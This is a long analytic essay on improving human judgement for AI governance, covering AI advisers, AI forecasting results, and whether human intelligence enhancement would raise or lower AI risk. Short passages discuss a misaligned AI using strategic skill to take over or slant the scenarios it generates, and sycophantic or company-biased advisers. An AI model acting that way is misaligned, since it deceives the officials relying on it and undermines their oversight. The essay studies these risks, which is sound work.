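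Since 2015, the US Congress has attached a condition to the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew the condition every year, so it could lapse without anyone voting to allow edited babies.

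## AI tools that support human judgement

Officials can already use AI systems to help with hard decisions, without drugs or surgery, but it is less clear that this enhances the officials themselves. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which helps people get the right answer to a long multiplication without making them better at arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for changes in how a person functions, and use "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves people's decisions.

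It matters whether an AI tool improves officials' own judgement or only gives them good answers, even when the resulting treaty would be equally good. AI advisers make mistakes, and an official who has only learned to operate the tool will not notice them.

### Amplification and delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose two conditions for amplification. The person and the AI together must do better than either would alone, and the person's unaided skill must not decline. They measure the first like this:

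gain = (score together − better score alone) ÷ better score alone

In their example, an engineer diagnoses faults correctly 70% of the time, an AI 80% and the two together 92%. The gain over the AI alone is (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80, or 15%. Comparing the pair with the engineer alone would suggest a much larger benefit, but the AI could have reached 80% without the engineer. To check the second condition, an employer periodically tests the person without the AI. If those scores fall, Di Santi and Florida call the arrangement delegation, however good the joint results are.

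They also divide the AI's score by the joint score, and treat a result above 0.8 as a sign that the AI dominates. This measure is less useful because the joint score can't exceed 100%, so any team whose AI is right more than 80% of the time would count as dominated by it, even if the person corrected every mistake.

Di Santi and Florida tested their measures on 1,000 simulated workers. The workers' skills grew with practice, grew very little when the AI helped, and faded with reliance on it. Workers who always used the AI did exactly as well as the AI alone and ended up with almost no skill. Those who used it half the time did 1% to 8% worse than the AI. No group beat the AI until the researchers changed the model to let workers' remaining skill improve the AI's output. The simulation therefore clarifies the definitions but provides no evidence about real people.

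At the end of the simulation, unaided skill was barely changing in any group, including the one that had lost nearly all of it, presumably because that group had little left to lose. An agency that saw stable skill among its staff could therefore miss an earlier loss unless it had tested them before introducing the AI.

### An official who cannot judge the plan

Suppose an official deciding 100 yes-or-no questions about AI policy would get 60 right alone, while an AI adviser would get 80 right. If the official can't judge the adviser's recommendations and follows all of them, 80 decisions will be right. That is a large improvement for the country, but Di Santi and Florida's formula gives a gain of zero.

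Human review of an adviser's plans improves decisions only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose 80 of an adviser's 100 plans are good. If an official corrects 5 of the 20 mistakes but overrules 8 of the good plans, only 77 decisions will be right, fewer than if the official had accepted every plan. If the official corrects 10 mistakes and overrules 4 good plans, 86 decisions will be right, 7.5% more than without review.

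Delegating a decision can be sensible. Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who doesn't want to learn about investing and leaves his savings to a trusted adviser. They see nothing wrong with this, but they are less comfortable with someone who defers to an AI on serious moral choices and can only repeat its reasons. Theodore can also check his adviser's results by looking at his balance each year, whereas a minister may never find out whether a treaty worked.

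The second condition misses this case, because an official who never had the skill cannot lose it. A stricter test would require the official to explain, without the AI, which assumptions the plan depends on and what evidence would count against it.

One philosophical reply is that a reliable adviser becomes part of its user's mind. Andy Clark's conditions for this are that the resource is dependably available and easy to reach, and that the user accepts its information more or less automatically. An official who follows every plan the adviser produces meets all of these conditions. But automatic acceptance also stops the official from catching mistakes, so the arrangement would be no safer even if the theory, which Erler and Müller call controversial, were correct.

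A better approach is to change how the AI adviser works. Erler and Müller describe a proposal for a "Socratic" AI that questions people about their reasoning instead of giving them conclusions. Di Santi and Florida suggest asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

This second idea has a statistical rationale. Suppose an AI's forecasts are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and an official's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average gives the official's forecast a weight of 20% and reduces the typical error to about 9 points. A simple average would be wrong by about 11 points, which is worse than the AI alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the official's forecast is zero. People who read the AI's answer first are more likely to repeat its errors, which raises the correlation and makes it more likely that their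 forecasts add nothing to the AI's.

### What experiments with AI assistance have found

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that teams of people and AI often do no better than the stronger of the two would alone. Results depend heavily on the task.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) contrasts two groups of experiments. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assistance raised the productivity of 5,179 customer service agents by 14% on average and by 34% among the least skilled. In an experiment with about 444 professionals, AI also narrowed differences in the quality of their writing. But in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, the result depended on whether the AI could do the task. Everyone gained on tasks within its abilities, but consultants who relied on it for tasks beyond them did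 worse than those who worked without it. Less skilled consultants were more likely to make this mistake.

An concludes that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on routine work but helps experts more on complex judgements. If so, an AI adviser would help an experienced treaty negotiator more than a new minister. The evidence is weaker for complex judgements than for routine work. An's own evidence is informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and few experiments have tested both effects together. Newer models can also do work that the models in the consultants' experiment could not, so the boundary of what AI can do well has moved, but a minister still would not know where it is.

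People may also misjudge how much the AI has helped them. In a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but estimated that they had been faster. The tools have since improved a great deal, so they may no longer slow programmers down. The mistaken estimate is more worrying for AI governance, because a minister who feels sharper after consulting an AI has no objective measure to check that feeling against.

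Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, could add to the problem. An argues that an expert's corrections improve the AI's answer, while a novice's mistaken objections make it worse. A minister with strong convictions could come away with a more polished version of them.

AI advice can also affect people's judgement after they stop using it. Di Santi and Florida cite experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI's biases when they later made decisions without it. This is different from losing a skill through lack of practice, but a test without the AI could detect both. An calls for studies lasting several years that track expertise with and without AI assistance. An agency could help by randomly choosing which staff must write down their own view before consulting the AI, then testing everyone without it a year later.

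### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI has advanced fastest on the part of strategic judgement that is easiest to score. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where 0 means that the teams did equally well:

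| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

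A second comparison, ForecastBench, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that this would happen slightly later, around the end of 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

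Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people who are no longer taking part. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that some ForecastBench questions come with a prediction market's price, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. On those questions, an AI and a superforecaster who both stay close to the market price will get similar scores, whatever their skill.

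Neither objection applies to the Metaculus results, which compare people and bots in the same season. So the best AI forecasters now roughly match the best humans on standard questions. They are also much faster. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

Policy decisions usually depend on conditional questions, such as how signing a treaty would change the chance of a disaster. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

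A correct answer to an "if" question, such as how likely a disaster is if governments sign an AI treaty, can still mislead people about the treaty's effect. Governments might sign only once AI had become visibly dangerous, so disasters could be more common in futures with a treaty even if the treaty made them less likely. To isolate the treaty's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that are otherwise alike. An AI can work through many more combinations of conditions than a person can, but nobody can rerun history to check the result. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

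Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous maths problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One unlikely event is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that an adviser's good general record is a poor guide to how well it forecasts AI.

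### Tools for strategic awareness

De Neufville thinks the harder problem is what to do with accurate forecasts, because a decision-maker can't tell from a probability alone why something is likely or what would change that. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes three tools that would give decision-makers more context.

The first tool would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. A minister might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this into several precise questions, look up similar past cases, search for recent news and estimate the probabilities. It would also explain how the precise questions differ from what the minister had in mind, and warn if its record on the subject was weak.

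The second tool would automate scenario-planning exercises like Intelligence Rising, which facilitators run with human players. The user describes a situation and a possible action. AI systems play the governments and companies involved, while another acts as game master and judges the results of their moves. After hundreds of runs, the tool reports which outcomes were common and where a small change made a large difference.

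The third tool would help people understand current events. Someone reading about a company's sudden support for regulation could click on the story to see who stands to gain, along with rival explanations and the evidence for each. The tool would rely mainly on public documents, so organisations with private information would keep an advantage.

Simple versions of all three are already feasible. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks' work on pilot projects of this kind. According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, several are continuing, some with the foundation's support. The foundation supported *Deep Future*, an AI agent for scenario planning, which its maker describes completing several days' worth of analysis in 15 minutes. That shows how quickly scenarios can now be produced, but not whether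 they lead to better decisions.

### AI that is itself a good strategist

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai proposes making AI systems themselves strategically competent. Dai argues that a sufficiently competent AI might recognise that using AI to build ever better AI is too dangerous while alignment, philosophy and strategy lag behind. It could then use argument and advice to help people arrange a pause. The proposal is for people who are fairly confident about the alignment of roughly human-level AI but worry about what comes next.

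Dai previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical competence, but now thinks that may be too hard. Strategy also lacks feedback, so developers would still depend on people's opinions of the AI's advice. But Dai thinks the target is clearer than in philosophy, and that high-level strategy extends simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train.

Some writers would prefer AI systems to refuse to work on more powerful AI. Dai objects that the systems may not be competent enough to see why they should refuse, and that a company could treat refusal as a fault and train it away. AI advice leaves the decision with people, but one commenter fears that companies could train away inconvenient advice just as easily, by penalising accurate assessments of the risk.

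Dai acknowledges that the main danger is a misaligned AI using better strategy to take over. One response is to build tools that improve the strategic competence of groups of people rather than of AI. People would set the goals, compare answers from several sources and decide whether to act, and a forecasting tool needs no long-term plans of its own. This probably reduces the danger of a takeover, but by less than it seems if the tool runs on the same model as an AI strategist would, because a misaligned model could also slant the scenarios it generates.

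Tools for groups can also be misused. A scenario planner that helps inspectors predict how a government might cheat on an AI treaty will also help that government cheat. Forethought warns that its proposed tools could help people scheme. If better answers require ever more computing power, the richest users could also outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had access to them, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

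### Checking advice that nobody can test

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a minister accept a weak treaty now instead of holding out for a stronger one. The minister cannot try both. They can start with the adviser's forecasting record, then ask what the plan implies for the next six months, such as whether the rival government will admit inspectors. Forethought similarly suggests checking which parts of a scenario come true and using the results to judge how far to trust the rest.

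Tests on past crises provide answers sooner. The minister's staff could give an AI only the information available in 1962 and ask how to handle the Cuban missile crisis. But the AI's training data may include what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as one reason to doubt claims that AI beats superforecasters on old questions.

Staff can also check the adviser for the inconsistency Friedman found in officials by asking it, in separate sessions, how likely a rival is to comply with the treaty and how likely it is to cheat. To test for sycophancy, they could present the same plan once as the minister's own and once as an opponent's, and see whether the adviser's verdict changes. The minister needs testing too, and An suggests occasionally showing users work with a subtle flaw to see whether they catch it.

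Erler and Müller point out that a company could program an adviser to favour the company's interests. This is an acute problem for AI governance, because the minister may be using one AI company's product to decide how strictly to regulate AI companies. Erler and Müller recommend certification, and advisers that justify each recommendation in detail. The minister's staff can use a justification to check facts and spot missing options, but they can still be persuaded by one that is wrong.

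An adviser could pass all these checks and still be wrong about a treaty's long-term effects. That is a reason to prefer plans that a government can reverse, with agreed warning signs that would trigger a review. If a decision is permanent, a good record on short-term questions should count for much less.

### When leaders' AIs disagree

A second adviser is another possible check. If two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 68% of the time and be right in 94% of those cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. But if both run on the same model, as when two governments consult the same AI, they may make the same mistakes. The advisers' agreement could then add almost no evidence that they are right, and the governments may be much less safe than they feel.

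Suppose the American president's AI adviser estimates a 70% chance that China would cheat on a treaty, while the Chinese leader's AI adviser estimates 30%. The two systems may have different information, or their training may have biased them towards their own governments. To find out, officials from both countries could give both systems the same evidence and ask them the same question. If the estimates converge, the gap came from differences in evidence. If they don't, the systems differ, and the officials can ask each system which piece of evidence most affected its estimate. Governments would be reluctant to share secret intelligence, so the test might have to leave out the evidence that matters most. Forethought sketches a similar tool for public disputes, which would show how each piece of evidence supports each side and let readers enter their own starting assumptions.

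One commenter on Dai's proposal hopes that an impartial AI could recommend a cooperative strategy to everyone, but is unsure whether such strategies exist. Another expects strategic competence to improve as models do, but thinks it will take deliberate work on auditing and institutions to produce advice that rival actors can all check and trust.

Even then, better advice might not give the leaders a way out of the race. If neither leader can verify that the other has paused, two accurate and loyal advisers could both recommend racing. An AI could help design an inspection system, but both governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

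## Whether enhanced people would make AI safer or more dangerous

Anything that makes people think better could help those building dangerous AI as well as those trying to prevent it. TsviBT has written an essay on each side. In the first, he argues that intelligence amplification would probably lower the risk of human extinction from AI. The second, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why it might raise that risk. He doesn't fully believe many of them, but writes that some give him "real pause". He assumes in both essays that AI able to outthink humanity would kill everyone unless somebody had already solved alignment.

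### The reversal test

TsviBT's shortest argument is that raising human intelligence would probably lower the risk from AI, because making people less intelligent would not lower that risk, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest.

He borrows this from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006), which imagines a safe and affordable way to enhance intelligence in order to expose status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. Someone who opposes a rise in intelligence should say whether they would welcome a fall. If they reject both, they must think the present level is about right. LessWrong's page *Reversal test* quotes the reasoning that when something could take many values, very few can be better than those on either side, so anyone who thinks the current value is one of these needs to explain why. Bostrom and Ord find the case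 for cognitive enhancement very strong when judged by all its consequences, of which the risk from AI is only one.

The present level of human intelligence could be the safest for now, and not by coincidence, because institutions may have adapted to it. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to check every data centre large enough to train a dangerous AI. If much more intelligent researchers learned to train one on a few ordinary computers, the inspectors would miss it. A sudden fall in intelligence could also make the treaty fail, because somebody has to understand the inspectors' reports.

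This objection applies mainly to fast change. If ability rose slightly with each generation, inspectors and lawmakers would improve along with researchers. But such a slow rise would be of little use to anyone who wants enhanced people to deal with AI.

A critic could also reject the first step by arguing that if everyone were somewhat less intelligent, dangerous AI would take longer to build and governments would have more time to agree on a treaty. This critic passes the reversal test, because they think a fall in intelligence would lower this one risk, however bad it was for everything else. The test therefore can't settle whether enhancement would make AI safer without some idea of what extra intelligence would speed up.

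### Reaching the same end sooner

The simplest answer is that enhanced people would speed up both AI and alignment, so humanity would probably meet the same disaster sooner. A commenter made this objection to Wei Dai's old plan of waiting for a generation of geniuses. Most of today's geniuses don't work on making AI safe, and the commenter thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI.

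Some invented figures show how this works. They give the number of years each task would take, counted from the day enhanced people start work:

| Scenario | Dangerous AI | Alignment | Enforceable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| All research twice as fast | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| AI research twice as fast, alignment three times | 6 | 5.3 | 10 |

Without enhancement, the treaty arrives two years before the danger. If all research goes twice as fast but diplomacy does not, the treaty arrives four years too late. Speeding up all research equally can therefore be harmful, because it leaves less time for everything that doesn't speed up. Enhancement helps in the third case, where alignment speeds up much more than AI research. With these figures, alignment's speed-up factor must be at least a third larger than AI research's (16 ÷ 12) for alignment to finish first.

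Whether enhanced people make AI safer or more dangerous could depend on the careers they choose. Suppose 10,000 people build AI, 1,000 work on alignment, and each field's speed is proportional to the number of people in it. If 1,000 enhanced people join and split the same way, about 9% of them will choose alignment and both fields will speed up by the same percentage. Any larger share would speed up alignment more than AI development, but about 41% would have to choose alignment for it to finish first.

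### Narrow targets and many attempts

TsviBT expects extra intelligence to favour good outcomes because they are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon also has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Similarly, he thinks building an AI that causes havoc takes fewer ideas than building one that benefits humanity.

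Another difference is that people trying to build powerful AI can fail hundreds of times and learn from each failure, while people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt with a system capable of killing them. Those working on safety therefore have to rely on theory and foresight. TsviBT thinks good government has a similar problem, because a country can't try dozens of constitutions in a century to see which works best.

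But alignment could need brilliant people more than AI development does and still benefit less from them, as TsviBT's second essay explains. A new training method often works with many kinds of model and data, so one good idea quickly leads to others, and many teams can pursue them at once. A new idea in alignment is more likely to reveal another condition that any solution must meet, and researchers have to understand the known conditions before they can search in the right place. TsviBT compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that whole families of proof strategies cannot work. A newcomer who hasn't learned those results could spend years on a strategy that has already been ruled out.

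Progress in other fields would also help AI developers more than it would help safety researchers. Faster chips, better algorithms and discoveries about the brain could all help to build some kind of mind, but fewer of them would help to make it safe.

TsviBT concludes that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while AI development can also use large numbers of fairly intelligent ones. Even a small gain across a whole population would add to both groups. If everyone gained 3 IQ points, the number of people above 160 would rise by about 128% and the number above 130 by about 58%. The group above 130 would still grow by far more people, about 13,000 per million compared with about 40 per million above 160.

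### What extra intelligence would speed up most

TsviBT expects human enhancement to affect two kinds of AI research differently. Large-scale research applies proven ideas with huge data centres and budgets. Blue-sky research looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Large-scale research is more likely to produce dangerous AI at any given moment, but governments can find and regulate its data centres. Blue-sky research matters more in the long run, depends more on difficult ideas and is much harder to regulate.

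A standard formula from computing shows why tasks that depend more on thinking gain more from intelligence:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of time spent thinking, and k is how many times faster enhanced people think. Suppose k is 3. If blue-sky AI research is 90% thinking, it goes 2.5 times as fast. If half of alignment research depends on the kind of thinking that IQ improves, and the rest on patience and humility, it goes 1.5 times as fast. If work on a treaty is 20% thinking and 80% explaining, persuading and waiting for other governments, it goes only 1.15 times as fast.

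With invented starting figures, enhancement would cut the time to dangerous AI from 12 years to 4.8, to alignment from 16 to 10.7, and to the treaty from 10 to 8.7. But if reaching dangerous AI mostly takes large-scale research, and thinking takes up only 40% of the time, dangerous AI would take 8.8 years and arrive just after the treaty. So the effect of enhancement depends heavily on whether AI is held back by a lack of ideas or of computing power.

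Fear of enhanced people could also speed up AI development before any of them started work. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that AI companies might hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them. A government might also hurry if a rival were enhancing its population and keeping the method to itself.

### Abundance

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, TsviBT expects enhancement to weaken the case for rushing towards powerful AI, because geniuses could provide cures and cheap energy without such AI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and would have more time to care about the long term. He points to the last few centuries, when health, leisure and liberty improved alongside industrial wealth.

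But those centuries also produced nuclear weapons and AI, and wealth pays for data centres. Better medicine wouldn't stop investors from wanting profits or governments from fearing a rival's AI. The benefits would come only after enhanced people had worked for years, and some would have spent those years speeding up AI. Abundance would probably have the most effect on public opinion, since voters who aren't waiting for a cure have less reason to accept the danger from AI.

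TsviBT also speculates that some gifted children turn to AI after bullying or a stifling education, because building AI is an ambitious project they can pursue without many colleagues or anyone's permission. If they had more friends who were also gifted, they might prefer to do science together. He doesn't know how common this is, and says it could be 4% or 40%.

### Strength without self-control

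TsviBT warns that raising IQ alone could be like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. However, if better reasoning directly improves judgement, people with higher IQs would also gain some judgement. For example, if strategic skill rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of IQ, a gain of 30 IQ points (two standard deviations) would improve it by 0.6 standard deviations. Enhanced people could still be dangerous because their intelligence would increase much more than their judgement.

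The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a similar argument in a 2008 paper on the "perils" of cognitive enhancement. *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010) explains that they fear enhancement by drugs or genetic engineering would speed up science and so give a morally corrupt minority more powerful means of doing harm. They therefore want moral enhancement, such as strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, to come before cognitive enhancement or at least at the same time. But improving the average person's morals would not remove the danger if one person could cause a catastrophe.

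Fenton replies that nobody knows how to do this biologically, and that cognitive enhancement could produce the science needed to find out. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese discuss the philosopher John Harris's objection that waiting for moral enhancement would delay life-saving progress. They add that waiting would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself.

These replies are less convincing when applied to AI because the order of discoveries matters. If cognitive enhancement led to moral enhancement in 20 years but to dangerous AI in 10, the moral enhancement would come too late. Fenton's reply also applies mainly to biological methods, since teachers and parents already try to make children kinder without waiting for new science.

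*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* makes a different objection, that the two aims are not really separate. It argues that to improve someone's thinking, one must aim partly at moral goods that good thinking requires. This may be true if good thinking is defined broadly, but parents choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ don't have to aim at any moral good.

Malice is also only part of the problem with AI. A kind researcher who believes AI will cure disease could rush to build it and cause a disaster by mistake. More altruism might even make that researcher rush more. To prevent such a mistake, the researcher would need to be better at doubting their own conclusions.

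A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* fears "unaligned" superintelligent humans, who would still have tribal loyalties and biases. The commenter suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement. People would then have to agree on what counts as a moral improvement, and they already find it hard to agree on what counts as wisdom. Anyone who could afford their own enhancement could also refuse the condition.

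### Is judgement the bottleneck?

All of these arguments assume that better thinking would change what people do about AI. But voters, parties, boards and investors choose leaders for many reasons besides good judgement. Every large country already has many citizens who are more intelligent than its head of government, and adding a few thousand geniuses would not change how people reach power.

Rivalry can also prevent a leader from acting on good judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander dislikes the idea of a slowdown because developers elsewhere might overtake American developers who slowed down, and because public criticism might discourage the most careful companies first.

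Better judgement would help if leaders were racing because they underestimated the danger. Suppose two executives would each pause in the face of a 20% risk of disaster if the other did too, but one wrongly thinks the risk is 1%. Correcting that mistake could make a deal possible. If both believe the risk is 20% but neither trusts the other to pause, they need inspections and penalties. Intelligence may still help in designing these, but the rest of the work is mostly negotiation and enforcement.

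TsviBT believes that more intelligent leaders of AI research would be more likely to stop, since most of them don't want everyone to die. He compares them to someone good at maths who sees the first thousand cases of a pandemic and knows when to be afraid. Very clever people can still deceive themselves, but he thinks this is harder when a danger feels near and concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it feel that way. For example, someone who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a needle that has just been in an infected person's arm, even though they can't see the virus.

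This may work for dangers that a leader has no reason to deny. But intelligence gives little protection against myside bias, and an executive whose company depends on its next model has a strong reason to believe the model is safe. No winning team in the Intelligence Rising games delayed its system over immediate safety concerns, though many of the players knew the field. An executive who stopped development might lose the job to someone willing to continue.

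TsviBT's general answer to objections about money and institutions is that if society directs many clever people into building dangerous AI, changing that is a very hard problem and may itself need more brainpower. He also doubts the sincerity of some critics, because people who truly believed that society turned intelligence to bad ends should be working to fix it. But someone can see that society would misuse more intelligence without knowing how to fix that. Until someone does, the same incentives will also lead most of the enhanced people to build AI.

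### Whose thinking to improve

If ideas are what is in short supply, researchers are the most obvious people to enhance. But a method that improves alignment researchers will also improve AI developers, who are more numerous and can usually pay more. TsviBT assumes anyone could get the enhancement, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be largely impractical and ethically fraught.

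Company leaders are far fewer, and one of them can stop a release without waiting for a new law. But a single mistaken company can release a dangerous AI, so improving the judgement of the most careful company achieves very little on its own. Suppose ten companies independently consider releasing equally dangerous models, and each has a 90% chance of recognising the danger. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Raising one company's chance of recognising the danger to 99% reduces this only to 62%, but doing the same for all ten reduces it to about 10%.

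Officials can make rules for all ten companies, so one good decision has a wider effect. They also have reason to listen to advisers more intelligent than they are, so they may not need enhancement themselves. They may instead lack time, legal power or the agreement of other governments. Enhancing a regulator's technical staff could make it harder for companies to mislead them, but only if the regulator can pay the staff enough to stay.

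Voters are the hardest group to reach with enhancement and may need it least. TsviBT believes that most people don't want anyone to advance towards superhuman AI. If he is right, the difficulty is turning that wish into enforceable law. Better judgement could still help voters recognise a law that looks tough but is weak, or keep supporting a pause after years without a disaster.

The method of enhancement also limits who can be chosen for it. A government can teach calibration to its treaty negotiators or give them an AI adviser, but it can't use embryo selection to target future ministers, because no one can tell which embryos will grow up to hold office.

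### Access and power

If only a few people could get a powerful enhancement, they might use it to evade everyone else's rules. TsviBT argues that wide access would be safer because it would strengthen the majority who want to restrain those few. But wide access would also make the enhancement available to everyone who builds AI. Supporters therefore have to choose between concentrating power in a small group and giving dangerous research many more talented people, unless they can regulate AI before the enhancement spreads.

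An early advantage could also grow. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* warns that people with better foresight and strategy can use them to gain money or influence, then use those to gain still better foresight. This applies to AI advisers as well as to biological enhancement. A company with the best strategic adviser could win more contracts, buy more computing power and keep an even better adviser for itself.

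*HIA and X-risk part 2* considers what might happen if the first enhanced people formed a close community. They might share the same mistaken ideas about AI and stop correcting one another, while everyone else trusted them too much. AI companies could recruit many of them at once. The first people to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless or willing to break rules. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement might defy it over AI too. People who missed out on enhancement might stop believing they had any say in the future.

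Some of these outcomes make others less likely, since people are unlikely to place too much trust in a group they persecute. Starting slowly with users from many countries and backgrounds would reduce several of the risks, as would offering enhancement for free. But starting slowly would also mean that fewer people are enhanced in time to help.

### IQ alone, or IQ with self-scepticism and wisdom

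Raising IQ alone would come closest to speeding up everything equally, though AI development would probably gain more than alignment. The main hope is that nearly everyone above some level of ability would see the danger for themselves. TsviBT imagines so many obviously cleverer and better-informed people warning against superhuman AI that today's developers would struggle to keep up their morale. This would require enhanced people to agree with each other. In his second essay, he notes that many people are still joining large-scale AI research despite years of prominent warnings, which is a reason for doubt.

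Self-scepticism would shift the balance towards safety more directly, because alignment researchers would gain more from it than AI developers. Alignment researchers can seldom rely on experiments to expose their mistakes. An executive who doubted their own safety case might also pay for outside tests. Unlike a higher IQ, better calibration would lead AI developers to few new inventions, so improving it alone carries little risk of speeding them up.

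Self-sceptical people could lose influence, though. If careful researchers leave AI companies because they doubt that the work is safe, more confident people will take their places. Wisdom could help them choose between leaving and staying to argue, but the company might still not listen. Both traits would therefore do the most good where many leaders have them, or where rules give cautious people the power to stop a project.

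Genetic enhancement would also require persuading parents to choose these traits. Even if genetic scores predicted wisdom and self-scepticism well, some parents might prefer a confident, ambitious child. A programme that offered selection for both IQ and wisdom could therefore still mostly raise IQ.

### What evidence would separate the views

Researchers could test the career argument without enhancing anyone by recording how many former contestants in international mathematics competitions went into building AI, making it safe, or neither. If the share choosing safety rose steeply with ability, that would support TsviBT's hope that more intelligent people see the danger. If the share stayed flat, the better guess would be that enhancement would speed up both kinds of work equally. The researchers would also need to ask about salaries and beliefs, since a contestant who thinks AI is dangerous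 may still take a better-paid job building it.

AI tools offer a way to test whether alignment research or AI development makes better use of extra ability. A funder could give a more capable assistant to randomly chosen researchers in each field, then have independent judges compare how much it sped up their work on problems of similar difficulty. An AI assistant isn't the same as a higher IQ, and progress in alignment is hard to judge, but a large difference between the fields would be informative.

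Researchers could test whether judgement is the bottleneck by asking executives and officials in advance what evidence would make them delay a model, then watching what they do when that evidence appears. If they recognise it and go ahead anyway, their incentives are more likely the obstacle, but if they fail to recognise it, training or better advice might help. An agency could also randomly assign calibration training to some of the teams that approve models, then compare how often trained and untrained teams ask for further tests and how often those tests find real faults.

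## Whether human enhancement can keep pace with AI

An enhancement that helped people handle AI safely would be useless if it arrived after they had lost control of AI. A minister can take a calibration course today, but a child born now from a selected embryo won't turn 20 until 2046.

### Lead times

| Method | Wait before anyone can use it | Further wait before it can improve a decision |
|---|---|---|
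| Calibration lesson or forecasting course | None | Minutes to an hour |
| AI adviser | None | Hours to weeks |
| Diary exercise in wise reasoning | None | About four weeks |
| Weekly practice in planning | None | 6 to 12 months |
| New drug | Often ten years or more | Hours to years |
| Implant that improves thinking | Unknown, possibly decades | Months to years |
| Embryo selection with today's scores | None | About 20 years |
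| Strong reprogenetics | 5 to 10 years with ample funding | 15 to 20 years |

The figure for drugs is the usual time from discovery to approval, but nobody has yet discovered a drug that makes healthy adults much more intelligent. Strong reprogenetics is the only method with a worked-out route to gains of 30 IQ points or more, and it is among the slowest.

TsviBT argues in an *FAQ* that drugs and implants could take decades to develop, even though they would work on adults and so wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up. Researchers who tried a new implant on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result. They couldn't use animals instead, because nobody can measure an animal's intelligence in a way that carries over to people. They would also need a test on which volunteers couldn't improve their scores through practice. Even a successful implant might take years to show its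 value, as the volunteer developed new ways of thinking. Implants probably also need at least a hundred times as many connections as they have now, and each tenfold increase could take several years.

Geneticists avoid much of this waiting because they can compare the genes and test scores of people who are already alive. TsviBT writes that he would probably join an effort to enhance adults if there were one on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

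### When enhanced researchers could start work

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years. In *New cause area*, he allows another 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, noting that von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. If the money arrived now, the first contributions would come between these dates:

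earliest: 2026 + 5 + 15 = 2046

latest: 2026 + 10 + 20 = 2056

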